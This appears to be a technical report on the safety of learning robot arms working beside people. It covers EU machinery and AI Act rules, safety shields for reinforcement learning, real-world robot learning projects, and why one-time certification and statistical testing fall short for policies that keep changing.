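In ordinary English, "self-evolving behaviour" suggests behaviour that keeps changing, which would exclude the frozen detector. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues for a broader reading that includes learned behaviour regardless of when the learning took place. Its opinion has no legal force, but it has practical support. TR 5469 allows only offline learning inside a safety function, so the narrow reading would limit the category almost entirely to products that manufacturers are not supposed to build under current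 guidance.

The argument is not decisive, since legislators may well want a rule in place before such products exist. But a frozen network can miss a person just as one that keeps learning in use can, and the manufacturer has the same trouble explaining why. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a manufacturer who skips the outside assessment takes a legal risk.

The Regulation's general safety requirements also apply to the packing policy. Under Annex III, a control system with self-evolving behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. A boundary in the safety controller can enforce the movement space, but the task is harder to enforce. Lifting two parts at once arguably goes beyond the task of packing single parts of up to 5 kg, even if the arm stays within its permitted space, so the manufacturer would need something like the gripper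 limit to comply.

### How the AI Act applies to machinery

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* AI systems. An AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the law requires an outside assessment of that product. The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore also affects whether the AI Act's requirements apply. If the frozen detector does not need an outside assessment under the Machinery Regulation, it will generally not be high-risk under the AI Act.

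Originally, a manufacturer of high-risk AI for machinery would have had to meet the requirements of both laws directly. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, a list for which most of the Act does not apply directly. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, reports that this amendment was contentious for a long time and came at short notice.

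The AI Act still determines which systems in machinery are high-risk, but the requirements for those systems will move into the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus instructs the European Commission to add them to Annex III through *delegated acts*, detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers given to it by Parliament and the member states. These rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

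| Date | What changes for machinery |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including outside assessment of self-evolving safety components |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation to apply |

For about 18 months, a notified body will assess learned safety components under the Machinery Regulation without the AI-specific requirements. During this time, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act as evidence that they comply with Annex III.

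Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain, because standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They describe a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision but fails to recognise a person. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because the system kept no record.

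The objection about standards is sound, because a manufacturer can ignore a voluntary standard on record-keeping if no law yet requires the records. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other products, to 2 August 2028, so the delay is not unique to machinery. Machinery has a particular weakness if the Commission misses its deadline. The AI Act's requirements would then apply directly to high-risk AI in those other products, but not to a robot's person detector.

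Ståhl and Romani also worry that narrowing the term "safety component" any further could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The Omnibus already contains a new definition, under which a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. Braking to avoid a collision meets the first condition. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, AI that serves only automation or performance does not fulfil a safety function.

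The packing policy is there for automation, so it could be a safety component only under the second condition, that its failure endangers someone. If the scanner, the speed limiter and the gripper keep the worker safe whatever the policy does, its failure only stops production. If the limiter relies on a payload value from the policy, a wrong value can let the arm hit the worker's hand too hard, and the company can no longer treat the policy as mere automation. The policy would probably still not be high-risk, because the fifth and sixth categories of the Machinery Regulation require an outside assessment only for systems that ensure safety functions.

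## Letting a robot explore behind a safety shield

A policy that learns on a real robot arm has to try movements whose results nobody knows yet. Speed limits and protective stops can reduce the danger without using any information about the learning process. A *safety shield* can also protect people while the agent learns, by checking each movement in advance and making sure the robot always has a safe way to stop.

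### The safe exploration problem

TR 5469 describes *safe exploration* as the problem of enforcing safety requirements while an agent is collecting data and training. The requirements protect people, but they also restrict what the agent can learn, because an arm that never touches anyone gathers no data about which movements lead to a collision. TR 5469 considers the problem most serious when an agent can manipulate its surroundings, and it warns against random exploration by a system that is still connected to a dangerous process.

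Learning can take a lot of exploration. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) trained a simulated arm that chose its first 5,000 actions at random. At 200 ms per action, that is up to 17 minutes of random movement. The full training ran for up to 600,000 actions, or about 33 hours of robot time. An engineer could in principle supervise this on a real arm in manual mode, but would have to hold the enabling device the whole time.

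### A penalty, a budget or a shield

The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract points for them, but the agent may still accept a collision that saves enough time. If the designer makes the penalty too large, the agent may learn to stay still. Thumm and Althoff tried giving an agent without a shield a large penalty for collisions, and its training did not improve.

*Constrained reinforcement learning* replaces the penalty with a budget. The designer defines a cost c for each step alongside the reward r, and the agent has to

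maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] while keeping E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where E means the expected value and d is the budget. Researchers call this a *constrained Markov decision process*. The designer no longer has to decide how many points a collision is worth, but the constraint applies only to the average.

Suppose the cost is the energy of any collision with the worker's hand, and the budget is 0.01 J per packing cycle. Both policies in the table meet this budget. The speeds and forces in the table assume that the packing arm has an effective mass of 15 kg and that the hand is clamped.

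| | Frequent light contact | Rare hard contact |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 in 10 cycles | 1 in 1,000 cycles |
| Energy of each collision | 0.1 J | 10 J |
| Average cost per cycle | 0.01 J | 0.01 J |
| Speed of the arm | 0.12 m/s | 1.15 m/s |
| Force on the hand | about 120 N | about 1,200 N |

The force limit for the hand is 280 N. The policy with frequent contact stays well within it, but the other policy's hard collision reaches four times the limit. At six seconds per cycle, that collision would happen about every 100 minutes. Cutting the budget to a tenth could make it ten times rarer without reducing its force.

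The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) lists several methods that constrain the worst outcomes instead of the average. But an agent that learns from experience which outcomes are harmful still has to experience some of them, and with a real robot arm those could be collisions with a person.

A shield works whether or not the agent has learned to avoid harm. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a small grid world where an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. Before training, the software calculates the risk of ending up in the lava for every possible move from every position. During training, it blocks any move whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. In a second grid world, where an opponent chases the agent, the shield permits no risk, even if the opponent always makes the worst possible move for the agent.

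The shield can be separate from the learning algorithm. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), it filters each action the learner proposes, so the designer can use any learning method with it.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) compares a shield with two methods that use a cost budget, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. For each of four simulated tasks, the table gives the average score, followed by the probability of staying safe.

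| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 200; 1.000 | 200; 1.000 | 188; 0.910 |
| A second version of the pole task | 31; 1.000 | 152; 0.980 | 171; 0.811 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 91; 1.000 | −30; 0.995 | 73; 0.884 |
| Avoiding an obstacle | 32; 1.000 | 33; 1.000 | 33; 1.000 |

The shield stayed safe throughout but lost most of the score in the second pole task. In the car task, it had the best score of the three. The theorem guarantees less safety than was measured, with a probability of only 0.98 in three of these tasks and 0.90 in the car task. If 0.98 applied to each packing cycle, it would allow 12 unsafe cycles an hour.

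### How the shield checks a movement

Thumm and Althoff designed their shield for an arm with six joints, mounted on a table where a person also works. The agent receives the arm's joint positions and speeds, its goal, and the positions of the person's head and wrists. The arm then moves as follows:

1. Every 200 ms, the agent proposes a target angle for each joint, at most 0.4 radians (23°) from the present angle.
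2. A planner calculates a smooth path to that target.
3. Every 4 ms, the shield takes the next short step along the path and adds a full braking manoeuvre to the end of it.
4. The shield calculates the *reachable set* of the arm, meaning all the space it could occupy during this plan, and the reachable set of the person over the same time.
5. If the two sets do not overlap, the arm takes the step. If they do overlap, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

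Both sets are made of capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap. Each check takes about 0.5 ms on a laptop. The shield prepares the next plan while the arm carries out the current step, so the result is ready in time.

Checking every 4 ms lets the arm work closer to the person. If the shield checked only once per action, it would have to allow for everything the person could do in the next 200 ms. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 40 cm in that time, compared with less than 1 cm in 4 ms.

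The shield also has to allow for the time the arm needs to brake. In normal movement the joints accelerate at no more than 2 rad/s². Stopping from the top speed of 2 rad/s at that rate would take more than a second, and the person's hand could travel over 2 m in that time. The shield therefore brakes the joints at up to 10 rad/s², which stops them in about 0.23 s. The person's hand can travel only about 45 cm before they stop.

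When a check fails, the arm starts to brake but does not always stop. The shield keeps testing new plans during braking, and the arm speeds up again as soon as one passes. The arm brakes along the path that the agent chose, so a brief interruption only delays the movement.

### Why one verified stop is enough

The shield never has to predict the agent's behaviour beyond the next step. Thumm and Althoff prove this by induction:

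- **Start.** The arm is standing still, which counts as safe.
- **Next step.** Suppose the arm currently has a verified way to stop. If the new plan passes the check, the arm takes one step and has a new verified way to stop. If the plan fails, the arm uses the stop it already had.

In both cases the arm can still stop before the person reaches it. The same reasoning applies to every later step, whether the agent is exploring at random, has just updated its parameters or has learned something dangerous.

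The proof does depend on assumptions about the person, the sensors and the arm:

- The sensors measure the person's position to within a known error. A later version of the shield also allows for a known delay.
- No part of the person's body moves faster than 2 m/s.
- The arm follows the planned path exactly. The later version allows a known tracking error.
- A stationary arm is safe, even if the person walks into it.

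A learning agent can break the assumption about tracking. If the packing arm carries a double load, its motors may be too weak to brake as hard as the plan requires, so the check would pass but the arm would stop too late. The capsules must also cover anything the arm carries, such as a long bracket.

### Learning with and without the shield

To test the shield, Thumm and Althoff trained two agents in a simulator, one with the shield and one without it. The simulated person followed a motion-capture recording of somebody walking up to the table and working with a wrench. The researchers varied the person's position by up to 20 cm in each direction and the start time by up to a second. Each training run had up to 6,000 attempts, and an attempt ended if the arm and the person collided.

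In one experiment, the arm had to reach random positions, some of which the person blocked. In the other, the person always stood in the direct path, so the arm had to go around them or wait.

| | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals: dangerous collisions | about 20% of attempts | none |
| Random goals: success at the end of training | about 65% | about 65% |
| Person in the way: dangerous collisions | nearly all attempts in the first half of training, then about 25% | none |
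| Person in the way: outcome | did not learn to reach the goal | learned to go round the person |

At a collision rate of 20%, the unshielded agent would have hit the person about 1,200 times in the experiment with random goals. The shielded agent reached the same success rate but learned slightly more slowly. About 10% of its attempts ended when the person walked into the stationary arm. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way.

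The shield helped learning when the person stood in the path. A collision ended the attempt, so the unshielded agent rarely got far enough to discover a way around the person. With the shield, the arm stopped instead of colliding, and the agent could try something else.

The unshielded agent could react only every 200 ms, but it did no better when Thumm and Althoff let it act 50 or 250 times a second, so its slow reactions don't seem to have made the comparison unfair. A more important limitation is that every attempt used the same recording, so the success rates might not carry over to a person who moves differently, though the safety proof covers any movement up to 2 m/s.

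Thumm, Trost and Althoff (2024) cover a wider range of situations in *Human-Robot Gym*, a simulator with eight tasks, including lifting an object together with a person and handing objects back and forth. They tested agents on six of the tasks, with the shield always active. The agents learned to reach a position and to pick up and place an object, with a success rate of nearly 100% in the best case. They were less reliable at lifting with a person and at handing over an object, and none learned to take an object from a person or to build a stack with one.

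These results show that a safe agent can still perform its task poorly. The researchers attribute the poor performance mainly to how complicated the gripping and the human movement were. The results do not show what the shield contributed, because no agent trained without it.

Handing over an object requires contact, so a shield that always stopped the arm before contact would make the task impossible. For such tasks, the shield instead slows the arm to 5 mm/s before any possible contact. At that speed, the arm would take 20 seconds to move 10 cm.

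To check whether the agents had memorised the human movements, the team trained agents for the lifting task on seven recordings and tested them on two others. Performance fell only slightly. But the recorded people could not respond freely to the robot. When the robot was late, the simulator played a section of the recording back and forth until the robot caught up, whereas a real worker might reach over and take the part.

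### Allowing contact within energy limits

The SARA shield, which Thumm and colleagues developed from the 2022 design, allows contact at higher speeds. If the arm could touch the person during the next plan, the shield checks whether the contact could trap a body part. It then compares the arm's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, type of contact and tool shape. The arm may take its next step only if its energy is below the limit. Otherwise it carries out the last verified braking manoeuvre.

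A hand can be trapped between the robot's arm and a fixed surface, or between two parts of the robot's arm. The shield can rule this out if the gap is always wider than the hand, or if the part of the arm near the surface is moving away from it. The shield has to check that whole part, not just the nearest point, because one end may be swinging towards the surface while the other moves away. If the person's hands could touch each other, the shield treats them as one thicker body part.

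To measure how much work the robot could do, the team recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws. They then simulated a robot moving between two positions on the same table. The results table shows how much of its path the robot completed with a blunt tool, compared with a robot that ignored the person.

| Method | Path completed | Proven safe under the team's assumptions |
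|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever the person is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| The 2022 shield, which stops before any contact | 59.2% | Yes |
| Full speed, but 0.25 m/s when the person is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% | No |
| Energy limits that assume a stationary person | 83.4% | No |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% | Yes |
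| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

With people working beside it, a real arm completed 93.7% of its path under the SARA shield and 55.9% under the 2022 shield. The robot followed a fixed route in all of these tests, so they do not show how well an agent would learn behind the SARA shield.

SARA has a large and consistent advantage over stopping before contact. The benefit of classifying contacts is harder to explain. With a blunt tool, classification raised the result from 82.3% to 92.6%, but the paper lists the same energy limits for free and clamped contact with that tool, so classification should have made no difference.

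The team also measured collisions. They drove the arm into a device that imitates a clamped body part, five times for each of four tool shapes and five body parts, and no measurement exceeded its limit. For free contact, the arm struck a pendulum that weighed between 1.1 and 6.1 kg, and the energy transferred to the pendulum always stayed below the limit. This second test is weaker because, with an effective arm mass of 4.3 kg, even a perfectly elastic collision would transfer only about two thirds of the arm's energy to the lightest pendulum.

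SARA needs more assumptions than a shield that prevents contact:

- The person does not actively move into a harmful contact.
- The shield has a map of every fixed surface that could trap somebody.
- The person is not unusually large, unless somebody has told the system.
- A separate function limits the force that remains after the first impact.

At a packing bench, the most doubtful assumption is the one about the person's movement. The shield allows for a hand moving at 1.6 m/s when it calculates whether contact is possible, but counts only the arm's energy when it calculates how hard the contact would be. An arm with an effective mass of 4.3 kg reaches the hand's limit of 0.49 J at about 0.48 m/s. If the worker reaches towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the ISO formula gives about 410 N on a free hand, well above the limit of 280 N. This can happen in ordinary work, since people reach for parts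 all day.

The assumed speed is also lower than the 2 m/s that ISO gives for a reaching hand. If the arm takes 0.2 s to stop, the hand could come 8 cm closer than the shield allows for.

The map is also a problem because the boxes on the packing bench move. The integrator could mark the whole area where boxes may stand as a place where hands can get trapped, but the arm would then have to obey the stricter limits for clamped contact in the area where it does most of its work.

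### Barrier functions and predictive filters

A *control barrier function* is another way to correct an agent's actions. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is positive when the state x is safe and zero at the boundary. The controller accepts an action u only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is a positive constant. The closer the system comes to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. If the condition always holds, h can shrink towards zero but never become negative.

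Suppose the packing arm has to stay at least 0.5 m from the worker. If S is the distance between them, then h = S − 0.5. If the worker stands still and the arm approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ α(S − 0.5). With α = 2 per second, the arm may approach at up to 1.0 m/s at 1 m from the worker, but only 0.2 m/s at 0.6 m. If the worker is also approaching at 1.6 m/s, the arm has to retreat at 0.6 m/s or faster when they are 1 m apart. This simple version assumes the arm can change speed instantly, so a real one has to include the braking distance in h.

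When the agent proposes an action that breaks the condition, the controller usually picks the closest action that satisfies it. Parma and colleagues used barrier functions to control their simulated robot. Thumm and Althoff point out two difficulties with a related method that replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The software has to find an exact solution in the time available, and unknown human movements are hard to express as constraints.

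A *predictive safety filter* calculates several steps ahead and changes the agent's action as little as possible while making sure that a backup plan for reaching a safe state still exists. The shields described above use the same idea but consider only one kind of backup, braking along the planned path. A filter that also considers swerving may interrupt the agent less often, but it needs more computation.

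Methods for robots that work among objects do not always suit robots that work beside people. *X-Safe* (2026) blocks unsafe actions and transfers between types of arm with little tuning. Its guarantee is probabilistic and applies only where the surroundings hardly move, so it would not cover a worker reaching across the bench.

### Robots that already learn in the real world

Robots can now learn useful tasks on real hardware within hours. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained robot arms to assemble electronics, furniture and a car dashboard. Their system, HIL-SERL, took 1 to 2.5 hours to learn most tasks and 6 hours to learn to fit a timing belt. It succeeded in every test attempt, while policies that only imitated people succeeded in about 50% of attempts on average.

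An operator watched the training and could take control with a 3D mouse. The arm's controller made it behave as if a spring connected the gripper to its target position. The controller kept that target close to the gripper, so the spring could not pull very hard and the agent could try random movements without breaking the parts. For fast tasks, such as flipping an object in a pan, the agent commanded forces directly instead.

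These measures also reduce the danger to people, but they are not equivalent to a protective stop. The spring-like controller limits how hard the arm pushes, but not how much energy it has when it hits something. An arm under HIL-SERL also keeps going unless the operator notices a problem and acts, whereas an arm with an enabling device stops when the engineer lets go.

The company Physical Intelligence lets robots learn from longer periods of work. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a *vision-language-action model*, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Robots using it made espresso for 13 hours, folded laundry in an unfamiliar home and assembled boxes for a factory. Learning from their own attempts more than doubled their successes per hour on the hardest tasks.

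Each version of the model is a frozen policy that does not change while the robot is working. The team collects a batch of attempts, retrains the model and installs the new version. For box assembly, one round consisted of 600 autonomous attempts and 360 in which an operator could step in. The number of boxes per hour fell after the first round and doubled after the second. An update can therefore make a robot worse at its task, and nothing in the method ensures that its movements stay as safe as before. The reward depends on success and time, but not on how close the arm comes to a person.

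Operators intervened mainly to correct large mistakes and show the robot how to recover. Amin and colleagues note that even experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections. Some attempts ran without an operator monitoring them, so a nearby worker could not have relied on one to intervene.

Other groups update the policy while the robots are in use. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 two-armed robots that learned eight tasks, including restocking shelves and making tea. All the robots sent their experience to one learner, which regularly sent back an improved policy. Human intervention was optional. The average success rate reached 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world practice.

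This arrangement makes it harder for a worker to know what to expect. A robot at one bench may start moving differently because of something another robot experienced elsewhere. The number of robots is also growing. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes shared learning on up to 96 robots, without additional corrections from experts.

Training times are also falling. *ReF-HIL* (2026) reports a success rate of 90% after 18 to 63 minutes of active training on five real tasks, with human demonstrations and corrections. Shorter training makes it more practical to keep everyone out of the robot's reach while it explores. A company could train the packing arm behind a fence for an hour and freeze the policy before letting the worker return. This would remove the danger from exploration, but the frozen policy could still move the arm unexpectedly.

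### From a proof to a safety-rated function

The shield experiments and the real-world learning projects have each solved part of the problem, but none has had a real arm explore behind a verified shield while somebody works beside it. Thumm and Althoff's agents explored behind a shield only in simulation. The SARA shield controlled a real arm beside real people, but the arm followed a fixed route. Luo, Amin, Wang and their colleagues let real robots learn, and the protection they describe comes mainly from operators and gentle control. Thumm, Trost and Althoff report that an agent trained in their simulator has worked with people on a real robot, but it had done its exploring beforehand.

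Thumm and colleagues call SARA "certifiable", which reasonably describes the method but does not mean that anybody has certified it. The proof shows that the arm is safe if the assumptions hold and the computer calculates correctly. ISO 13849 also requires evidence about how often the equipment fails. At 250 checks a second, a shield that runs for 4,000 hours a year performs 3.6 billion checks. The proof cannot show how many will go wrong because of a faulty processor, a frozen camera image or a programming error.

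To use the shield as a safety function, a manufacturer would need to replace the laboratory's motion tracking with a person detector that has a known failure rate. The shield's calculation would have to run on hardware that detects its own faults, and an independent monitor would have to confirm that the arm is braking as planned. The manufacturer would also have to develop the software under the rules for safety functions and test the finished system on the real arm.

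Until then, an integrator can use the shield together with conventional protection. A certified scanner and safety controller could hold the packing arm at 0.26 m/s whenever the worker is near, with the shield running inside that limit. If the shield failed, the arm would still be moving slowly. But this setup would give up the shield's main advantage, which is letting the arm move faster near the worker. In the SARA simulations, a robot that slowed down near people completed 64.5% of its path, compared with 92.6% for a robot using the shield. A company can gain most of that difference only if the shield becomes safety-rated.

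## The assumption that behaviour is fixed and can be tested once

Before the arm starts work, an assessor rates its safety functions and the integrator completes the risk assessment. Both expect the arm to keep behaving as it did when they examined it. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after delivery, points out that existing standards suit machines with fixed, certified behaviour, not machines that change themselves.

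This expectation combines five premises, and a learning arm does not break all of them equally.

| Premise | Where the standards rely on it |
|---|---|
| Somebody can specify the task before use | The risk assessment starts from the machine's intended use, and every safety function needs a written specification |
| Somebody can list the hazards | The designer estimates and reduces risk one hazard at a time |
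| Tests today represent behaviour tomorrow | The integrator measures stopping times and validates safety functions before the arm starts work |
| Engineers can check each protective measure separately | Each safety function has its own specification and tests |
| Every significant change triggers a new assessment | The assessment is valid only for the arm, gripper, task and layout that the integrator examined |

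### Specifying the task and its hazards

The fixed packing program starts from a written requirement that the arm place single parts of up to 5 kg into boxes. An engineer can point to the code that meets each element of that requirement. A learned policy has no such written requirement. According to TR 5469, the choice of training data and the training objective replace it, so nobody can trace an individual behaviour back to a requirement.

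The packing policy's reward gives one point for each part in a box, whether the arm lifts parts one at a time or several at once. A programmer would have chosen between these when writing the first movement. In a frozen policy, training has already determined how the arm lifts parts, and the integrator can at least watch what it does. An online learner may lift parts one at a time in January and several at once in March.

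Limits on the arm are easier to specify than the task. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes *temporal logics*, formal languages for stating what must always happen, or must happen within a set time. An engineer could use one to require that whenever the worker's hand is within 0.5 m, the arm's speed must fall to 0.26 m/s or less within 0.2 s. That requirement makes sense for all three controllers, but there is no comparable formula for packing carefully.

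An integrator can list the hazards of a fixed program by following the arm through its cycle. For a learned policy, the list has to cover everything the hardware could do, such as throwing a part or trapping a hand against any surface within reach. This list is longer, but it is the same for a frozen policy and an online learner. It changes only when the hardware, the parts or the bench changes.

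The approach works less well for a learned detector, whose dangerous failures depend on what it has learned. TR 5469 gives the example of a camera system rewarded for detecting people, which may follow them around to keep detecting them and miss a critical event elsewhere. TR 5469 recommends checking that the test data cover every listed hazard in all its reasonable variations, but this check will not reveal a hazard missing from the list.

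### Whether tests still describe the arm

Engineers can test ordinary software efficiently because the structure of the code roughly follows the structure of the problem. If the packing program has a branch for full boxes, a test with a full box checks that branch. Most learned models lack this correspondence, according to TR 5469. A test with a full box may show little more than what the policy does with that box in that light.

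A frozen policy always computes the same function, but its inputs can change. TR 5469 calls this *data drift* and mentions new lighting and a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. *Concept drift* is harder to notice, because the inputs look the same but the right answer has changed. In TR 5469's example, a model uses a distance sensor to judge how close an operator may safely come. If the machine later runs faster, the old distance is no longer safe, even though the sensor readings look normal.

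With an online learner, the function changes too. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines verification, because behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers rigorously tested. This happens even if every update is an improvement.

Continued learning also gives more weight to common events than to rare ones. At six seconds per cycle, the packing arm completes 48,000 cycles in an 80-hour week. If the worker drops a tool into the box once a week, only one of those cycles gives the learner an example of it. The learner may gradually lose whatever it had learned about reacting to a hand that suddenly reaches in after the tool.

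### Checking each measure separately

In a conventional design, engineers assign one or more protective measures to each risk and try to keep the measures from interfering with one another. They can then test a scanner, for example, without worrying that improving it will weaken the brakes.

A policy's learned precautions are not separate in this way. Suppose the company adds training examples to keep the packing arm away from the worker's face. The same parameters control how the arm moves near hands, so the new examples may change that movement too. TR 5469 notes that engineers cannot be certain what effect such examples have had, and that examples added for one risk can affect the measures against others.

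Engineers can still test all the learned precautions together if the policy is frozen, but if it keeps learning online, the interference can recur at every update. The scanner, speed limiter and brakes remain separate from the policy, which is a good reason to put precautions there, but their settings can still depend on what the arm does, as the double load showed.

### Noticing that something has changed

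*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes that can invalidate a robot's safety assessment without any obvious failure. They include retraining, online adaptation, new firmware, a recalibrated sensor, a different tool or payload, and new users. It recommends targeted tests for minor changes. A change to the robot's body, its core behaviour or people's exposure to hazards may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

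Somebody usually has to decide to make such a change to a fixed program. The release of a new version of a frozen policy is also a clear event, though recalibrating a camera can alter the policy's behaviour without a new version number. There is no obvious moment to reassess an online learner. The arm may need a new assessment many times a day if every parameter update counts as significant, but its behaviour may drift a long way without one if no single update does.

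*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, calls this the "static certification problem". Under the proposal, a robot's authorisation would lapse when current performance data no longer support it. This is a sensible way to catch a rise in dropped parts or protective stops. It is much weaker against a rare, severe injury, because the performance data may look good until the injury happens.

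### Fixed programs change too

The behaviour of a conventional robot was never strictly fixed either. Technicians reprogram positions, integrators fit new grippers, and brakes wear out. If brake wear increases the packing arm's stopping time at 1.0 m/s from 0.3 s to 0.35 s, the required separation distance grows from 1.09 m to about 1.20 m, even though the task program has not changed.

Nguyen and colleagues argue for letting robots learn because wear, sensor drift and maintenance gradually make a frozen controller a worse match for the body it controls. Freezing a policy is therefore not always the safe choice. A robot that detects its brakes have weakened and learns to slow down earlier might be safer than one with a frozen policy.

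The comparison has limits, though. Wear is usually slow, and engineers know which measurements will reveal it. Reprogramming can be sudden, but a person decides to do it. An online learner can change quickly, without anyone deciding it should, in any way that the hardware and the external limits allow. So while all three controllers need change control, the online learner needs much more of it.

Hardware changes can also be worse for a learned policy than for a fixed program. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that replacing a gripper can invalidate learned behaviour, and that rolling back the software will not restore it. The earlier version of the policy also learned to work with the old gripper.

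### How long a policy would have to run without a failure

Suppose the company wants to rely on the packing policy to keep the worker safe, with no independent stop. The policy would then need to have fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, the limit for performance level d. The company could try to show this by running the arm and counting failures.

If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the company needs a run so long that an arm with rate λ would get through it without a failure only 5% of the time:

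e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives T = 3.0/λ

For λ = 10⁻⁶ an hour, that is 3 million hours, or about 340 years for one arm running day and night. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same figure, and 4.6 million hours for 99% confidence. A single failure during the test would raise the 95% requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

A large fleet collects hours faster. The table assumes that each arm runs 80 hours a week and 4,000 hours a year.

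| Running time without a failure | Total hours | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 arms for a week | 8,000 | above 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ an hour |
| 100 arms for a year | 400,000 | above 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour |
| 100 arms for 7.5 years | 3 million | above 10⁻⁶ an hour |

These hours count only if all the arms run the same policy. If the company installs an unrestricted update every Sunday, each version collects 8,000 hours, too few to show even performance level a. To collect 3 million hours in a week, the company would need 37,500 arms.

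For the calculation to hold, Ladkin also requires that future inputs have the same distribution as those in the test, that the software start from a defined state, that its chance of failing not depend on its earlier history, and that somebody detect every failure. A frozen policy that resets after each cycle might meet the condition about history. An online learner violates it by design, because its past experience is meant to change its future behaviour.

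Even experienced developers can be wrong about what their software depends on. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not use GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Packing cycles are not independent tests either. The 600 cycles in an hour may share the same light, boxes and worker, so they provide less evidence than 600 different situations. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make reliability estimates extremely optimistic.

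### Can a new version inherit the old one's record?

A company might argue that the old version's record should count in the new version's favour because the new version is an improvement. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) works out how much such a record is worth as evidence.

Suppose a robot's old detector for people fails on one demand in a million, and the company is 99% confident that the new detector is no worse. If it is worse, it could fail every time. Before any new tests, the cautious estimate of its failure probability is therefore about 1%, or 10,000 times the old figure. The old detector's record barely affects this estimate, because nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt about the update.

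Littlewood and colleagues also show that certainty about the improvement would not fully solve the problem. If the company starts from its beliefs about the old version and then updates them with tests of the new one, the result is still too optimistic. A made-up example shows how this can happen:

- The old version either has no fault or, with equal probability, has one that causes a failure in 1 demand out of 10. After 100 demands without a failure, such a fault is very unlikely, and the expected failure probability is about 3 in a million.
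- The new version is certainly no worse, because the same fault would now cause a failure in only 1 demand out of 100. But it could easily get through 100 demands with that fault, so the expected failure probability after the same test is about 3 in 1,000.

The improvement has made failures rarer, which also makes the fault harder to find.

### When the calculation does not apply

None of this testing is necessary if independent safety functions protect the worker whatever the policy does. TR 5469 recommends redesigning the system this way when engineers cannot test a learned model thoroughly enough.

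One objection is that conventional safety software does not pass the 3-million-hour test either. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) say they know of very few cases in which anyone has adequately demonstrated the reliability of safety-function software, although they believe this should be routine. They also think that statistics alone are rarely enough, and that an assessor usually needs to know how the software works internally.

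The objection is fair, but that second point explains why assessors can accept a protective stop, whose code an engineer can read and check. Nobody can yet check a large packing policy that way, so a company that relied on the policy for safety would depend much more on evidence from hours of operation.

### Freezing the policy and updating it in batches

The simplest way to handle a controller that keeps changing is to freeze it. According to Nguyen and colleagues, most learned robot controllers already stay frozen after delivery. They also describe self-improving robots as working in two loops. In the fast loop the robot acts with a fixed policy, and in the slow loop, which takes hours to months, it updates that policy. Separating the loops gives engineers a fixed version to test, and an old version to return to if the new one is worse.

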